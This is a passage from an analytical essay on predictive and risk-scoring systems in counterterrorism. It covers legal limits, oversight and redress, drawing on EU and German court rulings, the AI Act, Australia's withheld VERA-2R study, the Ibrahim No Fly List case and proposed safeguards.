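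People may accept more intrusion if they think it is necessary. Among New Yorkers who considered terrorism a serious threat, believing that the police were intrusive was barely correlated with legitimacy and cooperation (−0.08). Among the others, the correlation was −0.26. The difference is suggestive, but with about 150 people in each group it could be due to chance. Perceived fairness was correlated with legitimacy and cooperation in both groups (0.40 and 0.37).

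An agency that improves its model's accuracy may still lose cooperation if people consider the process unfair. Software could help by applying the same rule to everyone, which an officer acting on instinct may not do. But people also judge fairness by whether the authorities consult them and explain decisions, and an agency that keeps its criteria secret can do little of either. Publishing error rates for each community and consulting residents before introducing a model would address these concerns more directly than a small gain in accuracy.

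The surveys may also be a poor guide to other groups that governments come to see as a threat. Right-wing extremism was the largest category among Channel cases in Britain, at 42%. In the United States, an executive order of September 2025 labelled antifa, a loose left-wing movement, a domestic terrorist organisation. Among Muslims in New York in 2009, identification with America was the best predictor of whether they would report a threat, but members of a political movement may feel differently about the police and the nation.

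An experiment could separate the effect of a model from that of the search itself. Researchers could describe the same airport search to everyone in a survey, but tell one randomly chosen group that an officer had picked the traveller, another that a computer program had, and a third that the choice was random. They would then ask respondents how fair the search was and whether they would report a threat to the police. The researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. That is four times as many people as in the New York or London survey. Police could also study actual behaviour by comparing the number of tips from different areas before and after the public learns that a model is in use.

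## Legal limits, oversight and redress

People are more likely to consider a decision fair if they can contest it, and the law largely determines whether they can. European courts have set some of the strictest limits on predictive models, but these apply mainly to border units and police forces, and intelligence services have much more freedom.

### Machine learning and passenger records

The EU's passenger-record directive lets national units check travellers against "pre-determined criteria". After a Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's version of the law, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). For example, a country with no genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat may not screen all flights within the EU, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

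The judges also held that the word "pre-determined" rules out machine-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", which includes the criteria and their weights. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, traces the passage to an earlier opinion by the Advocate General, who advises the court.

Part of the reasoning is linguistic, since criteria that a program can rewrite have not been determined in advance. The judges were also concerned about human review. The directive requires staff to check each match, but a reviewer who cannot find out why the program flagged a passenger has little to check. The passenger has a similar problem in court, and will find it hard to show that a flag was discriminatory without knowing what caused it.

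The judgment's wording is narrower than the practical ban on machine learning that some lawyers read into it. A unit could train a model on past cases, stop it from learning further and have officials approve the result. That model would not change its own criteria, though the judges' concerns about review and redress would still apply. A short decision tree that officials can read might meet those concerns, but a random forest, like the one the NSA used to look for couriers, probably would not.

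Under the judgment, the authorities need not reveal the criteria to a passenger who complains, but the passenger must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security. Governments are most likely to use that exception in terrorism cases, so the passenger may have to rely on the judge to find any mistake.

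### Police data analysis in Germany

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of two state police laws (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). The laws let police try to prevent crimes by linking and analysing data they already held. Hesse was doing this with software from the American company Palantir.

The Federal Constitutional Court treated the analysis as an intrusion separate from the original collection of the data. Linking files can reveal things about a person that no single file contains, and police files also cover witnesses and people who only reported a crime. The intrusion is more severe if police use more data or more powerful methods, including self-learning systems.

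Legislators can therefore either limit the data and methods or allow far-reaching analysis only in serious cases. The second option requires an "identifiable danger", as DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) translates the term. This is a lower standard than the "specific danger" the court required for the profile search in its 2006 ruling. Police must have facts that point to a threat to something as important as human life, but they need not yet know how or when the harm would happen.

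Hamburg's provision on police surveillance software became void as soon as it was ruled unconstitutional. Hesse had until 30 September 2023 to amend its law, according to International IDEA's *Police use of surveillance software ruled unconstitutional* (2023).

### The EU's AI Act and the American framework

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction relies solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts.

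The Act does not apply to AI that agencies use exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, so it would not restrict an intelligence service that scored the whole population for such purposes. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, because they do not assess a person. The Act also does not count software as AI if it only applies rules written by people, as in Germany's search for sleepers. An official could therefore write a crude profile that the Act would prohibit if a program had learned it, although other laws might forbid it.

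Police systems that predict offending partly from other evidence count as "high-risk". Their makers and users have duties that include testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security, an area that the EU's rules leave out. It prohibited agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. It did not prohibit scoring individuals for terrorism risk, but it treated classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist as a "high-impact" use if this could affect matters such as their liberty or immigration status. Agencies had to test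 such systems, assess the risks and train the people who used them, though senior officials could grant waivers.

The framework was presidential policy, so a later president could change it without a vote in Congress. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to it and ordered a review of the policies made under that order. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 called for AI contracts that permit "any lawful use". Even as first written, the framework gave a wrongly flagged person no right to sue.

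### A withheld study in Australia

Australian courts can keep a convicted terrorist in prison after the sentence has ended. The judge must find it highly probable that the offender poses an "unacceptable risk" of committing another serious terrorism offence, and must also conclude that no milder measure would be enough. A supervision order, which lets the person live in the community under conditions, requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. Neither test sets the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

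Experts who advise the courts have used the Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, Version 2 Revised (VERA-2R). It uses structured professional judgement, which *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment* (2024) describes as discretionary but reliant on evidence-based guidelines. The assessor, usually a clinical psychologist, considers a fixed set of factors and then judges the person's risk without using machine learning.

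The government had records of doubts about the tool's accuracy while courts were relying on it. *That funny feeling in Division 105A of the Criminal Code* (Naylor, 2024) describes the case of Abdul Nacer Benbrika, whom a jury convicted in 2008 of leading a terrorist organisation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The Department of Home Affairs commissions a study of VERA-2R and a second tool, Radar |
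| May 2020 | The department receives the report |
| December 2020 | A court orders three more years of detention for Benbrika, whose 15-year sentence has ended |
| 2021 | The High Court upholds the detention law and cites the government's duty to disclose favourable evidence as one of its safeguards |
| About September 2022 | The official monitor of security laws, Grant Donaldson, obtains the report with a compulsory notice |
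| November 2022 | The report's existence becomes public |
| December 2022 | Benbrika applies for a review of his detention |
| December 2023 | A court releases him under supervision |

Donaldson learned of the study only because he visited the web page of one of its authors. Corner and Taylor, in *Testing the Reliability, Validity and Equity of Terrorism Risk Assessment Instruments*, had found that the evidence cited in both tools' manuals was of poor quality. When they had assessors apply the tools to written case descriptions, VERA-2R predicted outcomes poorly, and neither tool had acceptable inter-rater reliability, meaning that assessors often disagreed about the same case. That is especially worrying in a detention hearing, because the result may depend on which psychologist the government hires.

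The New Daily (2023) overstated the result when it reported that the study had found both tools no better than flipping a coin. Radar predicted well in the experiment, though perhaps because assessors relied on their own knowledge instead of the tool. Corner and Taylor did write that nobody could reasonably expect the tools to beat chance, but they inferred this from the weak evidence behind the tools. They warned that results outside an experiment would probably differ, and said that a tool with poor predictive validity could still help staff plan how to manage an offender.

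A tool that included every variable that studies have linked to radicalisation would very likely overfit, because there are so few terrorists to test it on. Their criticism that VERA-2R covers only 14.2% of the more than 1,500 such variables they found is therefore unconvincing. By their own account, only three themes were consistent across the research: social networks, being male and being young.

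In reasons published in June 2024, Justice Hollingworth of the Victorian Supreme Court, who released Benbrika, found that the government had breached its duty to disclose the study and other similar reports. Officials had understood how damaging the study could be, and one message showed them asking the researchers to rewrite it to make it more favourable to the department. The government blamed error and inadvertence, according to the *Statement* of the INSLM, the monitor's office. Hollingworth called the department's explanation "utterly disingenuous" and noted that nobody with personal knowledge of the decisions had given evidence.

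The study did not show that Benbrika was harmless. Hollingworth still found an unacceptable risk that he would radicalise others, although the government's own expert rated his risk as "moderate-low" and Benbrika's expert called it minuscule. She ordered one year of supervision instead of the three the government wanted, partly so that the government would not benefit from having withheld the reports.

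Whether the evidence could have justified the earlier detention is a separate question. Under the invented harm values used earlier, a month's detention required a 20% probability that the person was an attacker. If the harm of detention grows in proportion to its length, three years would do an innocent person 36 × 250 = 9,000 units of harm, and the required probability would be 9,000 ÷ 10,000, or 90%. A tool on which trained assessors disagree cannot by itself support a prediction that strong.

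The department continued to support both tools. It had commissioned further research from the Australian Institute of Criminology in 2022, and a later study, *Testing the reliability and validity of the VERA-2R*, applied VERA-2R to 50 people, all of whom had radicalised in Australia. The study therefore cannot show how often the tool would wrongly identify a risk in someone who had not radicalised. The two assessors also wrote the study, and they may have agreed more often than psychologists in different cities would.

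Nobody had clear responsibility for investigating the officials. Hollingworth referred the matter to the monitor, but Donaldson's successor replied that his job was to review laws, not individuals' conduct. The government then arranged a preliminary inquiry into whether to begin disciplinary proceedings. In another Benbrika judgment the next year, a different judge saw "serious questions" about how the government decided what to disclose, according to 11 St James' *Attorney-General (Commonwealth) v Benbrika (No 2)* (2025). If the first two reviewers disagreed about a document, the process did not require a third opinion, so in practice a single lawyer decided.

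Donaldson had recommended abolishing detention after a sentence ends. He doubted that anyone could ever validate predictions of extremist violence, because there were too few cases for statistical analysis. His objection would apply equally to a machine-learned score.

### Nine years to correct a form

Rahinah Ibrahim's case began with a simpler mistake. In 2004, when she was a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, an FBI agent filled in a form that asked him to tick the databases in which she should not be listed. He instead ticked the ones in which he meant to list her, and so put her on the No Fly List by accident, according to Just Security. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She flew home to Malaysia soon afterwards, but the State Department then revoked her visa because of "law enforcement interest in her as a potential terrorist", Courthouse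 News reported.

Ibrahim sued in 2006. The agent learned of his error only when her lawyers questioned him under oath, eight years after he made it, according to the court order quoted by Papers, Please! (2014). Eric Holder, then attorney general, had told the court that revealing her status or the reasons for it could cause significant harm to national security. In January 2014, after a five-day trial, Judge William Alsup ordered the government to correct its records so that the mistake would not spread further through its databases, but Ibrahim did not get her visa back.

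The dispute over legal costs lasted longer. Courthouse News reports that her lawyers asked for $3.6 million and Alsup approved about $420,000. In 2019 a larger panel of appeal judges ruled in her favour on the fees and described the government's conduct as "scorched earth litigation", according to Papers, Please!'s *Plaintiff in first no-fly trial wins another appeal on attorneys’ fees* (2019). Few people could find lawyers willing to work for so long with so little certainty of payment.

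No model flagged Ibrahim, and the error was unusually easy to prove because it was visible on a form. Someone flagged by a model would usually have to show that a prediction about their future was wrong, without any such document as evidence.

Procedures have improved since then, but mainly for people barred from flying. The government generally neither confirms nor denies that someone is on the watchlist, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, a 2025 report by Congress's auditors. Americans on the No Fly List can ask the government to confirm their status and, where possible, give its reasons. Nine people did so between December 2021 and September 2023. By the end of that period, the government had moved one to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open.

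Complaints also cover only a small part of the list. The list includes about 6,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. In that period, 268 listed people complained, fewer than one in 20 of these Americans, and officials removed about a third of the 268 from the list. The share of unjustified entries may be lower among people who never complained, but the complaints process provides no way to check.

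### An oversight board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can see classified material and examine a programme without waiting for a complaint. It published its review of the watchlist on 23 January 2025. Four days later, President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025). One seat was already empty, which left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three members to conduct business. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, says in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that Williams can make statements as an individual but cannot issue reports for the board.

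LeBlanc and another former member, Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 a judge found the dismissals unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate both members, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended that order. It then put the case on hold while the Supreme Court considered a similar dispute over the Federal Trade Commission, as Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025) record in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

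On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided that dispute in the president's favour, ruling that Congress could not protect trade commissioners from dismissal without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision makes it harder for LeBlanc and Felten to win, though they can argue that their board is different because it only reviews and advises. In November, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the appeals court to side with them.

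The board's staff continue to publish under rules the full board adopted in October 2024. In April 2026 they reported on Section 702, a law that lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. FBI searches of this data for information about Americans had fallen from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. The staff warned that too few searches could mean missed threats, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Civil liberties groups said the report was not the work of an independent, multi-member board.

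The staff may be right about the searches, and the drop in their number does not show whether the FBI was making too many before or is making too few now. But the board was meant to have members from both parties who could question such a conclusion and publish a dissent. A review of secret scores assigned to individuals would have the same weakness, and outsiders could not check the scores.

### How mistakes stay hidden

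Some secrecy is necessary. GAO reports the government's view that telling suspects they are on a watchlist could lead them to destroy evidence or avoid detection. But secrecy also concealed a clerical error in the Ibrahim case and an unfavourable study in Australia, and disclosing either seems unlikely to have helped a terrorist.

Legal remedies also depend on people knowing they have a reason to sue. Ibrahim knew because police arrested her at an airport. Others may never find out they have a reason if an analyst reads their messages after a model flags them, or if they fail a security check and the agency doesn't explain why.

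When companies supply predictive tools, their trade secrets may add to the state's secrecy. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered a risk score whose maker would not reveal how it weighted the factors. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 and required only that judges receive warnings about the score's limits. A defendant in a terrorism case might not even learn that there had been a score. VERA-2R posed a related problem in Australia, where the Department of Home Affairs was the only licensee. Researchers who wanted to test the tool there would probably have needed help from the department that relied on it.

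When many people contribute to a decision, each can hold someone else responsible for the result. The Australian psychologist applied a tool that others had designed, officials withheld the study, government lawyers presented the case, and a judge ordered the detention without knowing about the study. In a military system, the developer may say that the model only ranks people, the analyst may say that a commander set the cut-off, and the commander may say that an analyst checked the name. An agency can reduce this problem by naming one official who must justify each serious action and has the authority to refuse it.

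### Testing the proposed safeguards

A common proposal is to treat predictions only as leads, so that officials need other evidence before they act. This would have made the greatest difference in Xinjiang, where officials sent people to camps because of tags in a database. It would also have helped Ibrahim if the State Department had applied it to information from other agencies, because officials would have had to ask what the FBI's interest in her was based on. The rule is weak if the other evidence comes from the same records as the prediction. The rule also still permits the search that produces the lead, and the German court considers that search an intrusion in itself.

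A log of each decision would help investigators find out who was responsible. Hollingworth could reconstruct much of what happened in Australia because officials had left emails and file notes. The form that showed the mistake in Ibrahim's case existed from the start, but it did not help her until someone compared it with the instructions, so independent staff would also need to check a random sample of decisions regularly. For a system like Lavender, the log should record how long the review took and what evidence the officer saw besides the score. This information could settle the dispute over the reported 20-second checks.

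Agencies could also publish the number of errors they find. The French services already have to report such figures in private, and a yearly total would reveal little about any investigation. But an agency that never looked for errors would appear to make none, so agencies should also publish how many cases they checked and how they chose them. For watchlists, a random review of 300 of the roughly 6,000 listed Americans could, unlike complaints, estimate the share of unjustified entries to within about six percentage points.

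Outside testing is the most promising safeguard against overconfidence, but in Australia the department kept the test results to itself. A law could require testers to send their report directly to the courts and an oversight body when they send it to the agency. Testers also need to measure how many of a system's leads are correct. Bavaria had the Fraunhofer Institute SIT review the source code of its new police analysis system, according to Euro Security (2023). A code review can look for security flaws and hidden functions, but it cannot measure the accuracy of the leads.

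Even a good test may be inconclusive when there are few cases. Suppose that assessors rate 25 of 50 offenders as high-risk, and three of the 50 later commit another terrorist offence. A tool with no predictive power would have rated all three as high-risk about 12% of the time. The tester should then report that nobody knows whether the tool works, and a court should give its ratings little weight.

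Expiry dates force agencies to reconsider old decisions. If Ibrahim's listing had been set to lapse after a year unless an agent restated the grounds, somebody would probably have noticed that she had been put on the No Fly List by mistake. GAO explains that people can remain on the watchlist after the reasons for including them no longer apply, and an expiry date would address this. Programmes can have expiry dates too, but renewal can become routine. France introduced its algorithm as a trial and later made it permanent. Legislators could require evidence of results before each renewal, which would have been difficult to provide for Quiet Skies.

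Companies can also restrict what agencies do with their models. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no plans for such surveillance, which it considered illegal, but insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic replied that agencies can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into profiles. Anthropic sued after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

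Neither of Anthropic's conditions would have prevented the abuses feared from SKYNET or Lavender. SKYNET analysed the phones of people in Pakistan, not Americans, and officers reportedly approved Lavender's targets, so the system was not fully autonomous. A supplier may also be unable to see how a customer uses its model on a classified network. The customer can also switch to a competitor or use a model with downloadable weights. A law restricting the purchase and analysis of the records would apply whichever model the agency used.
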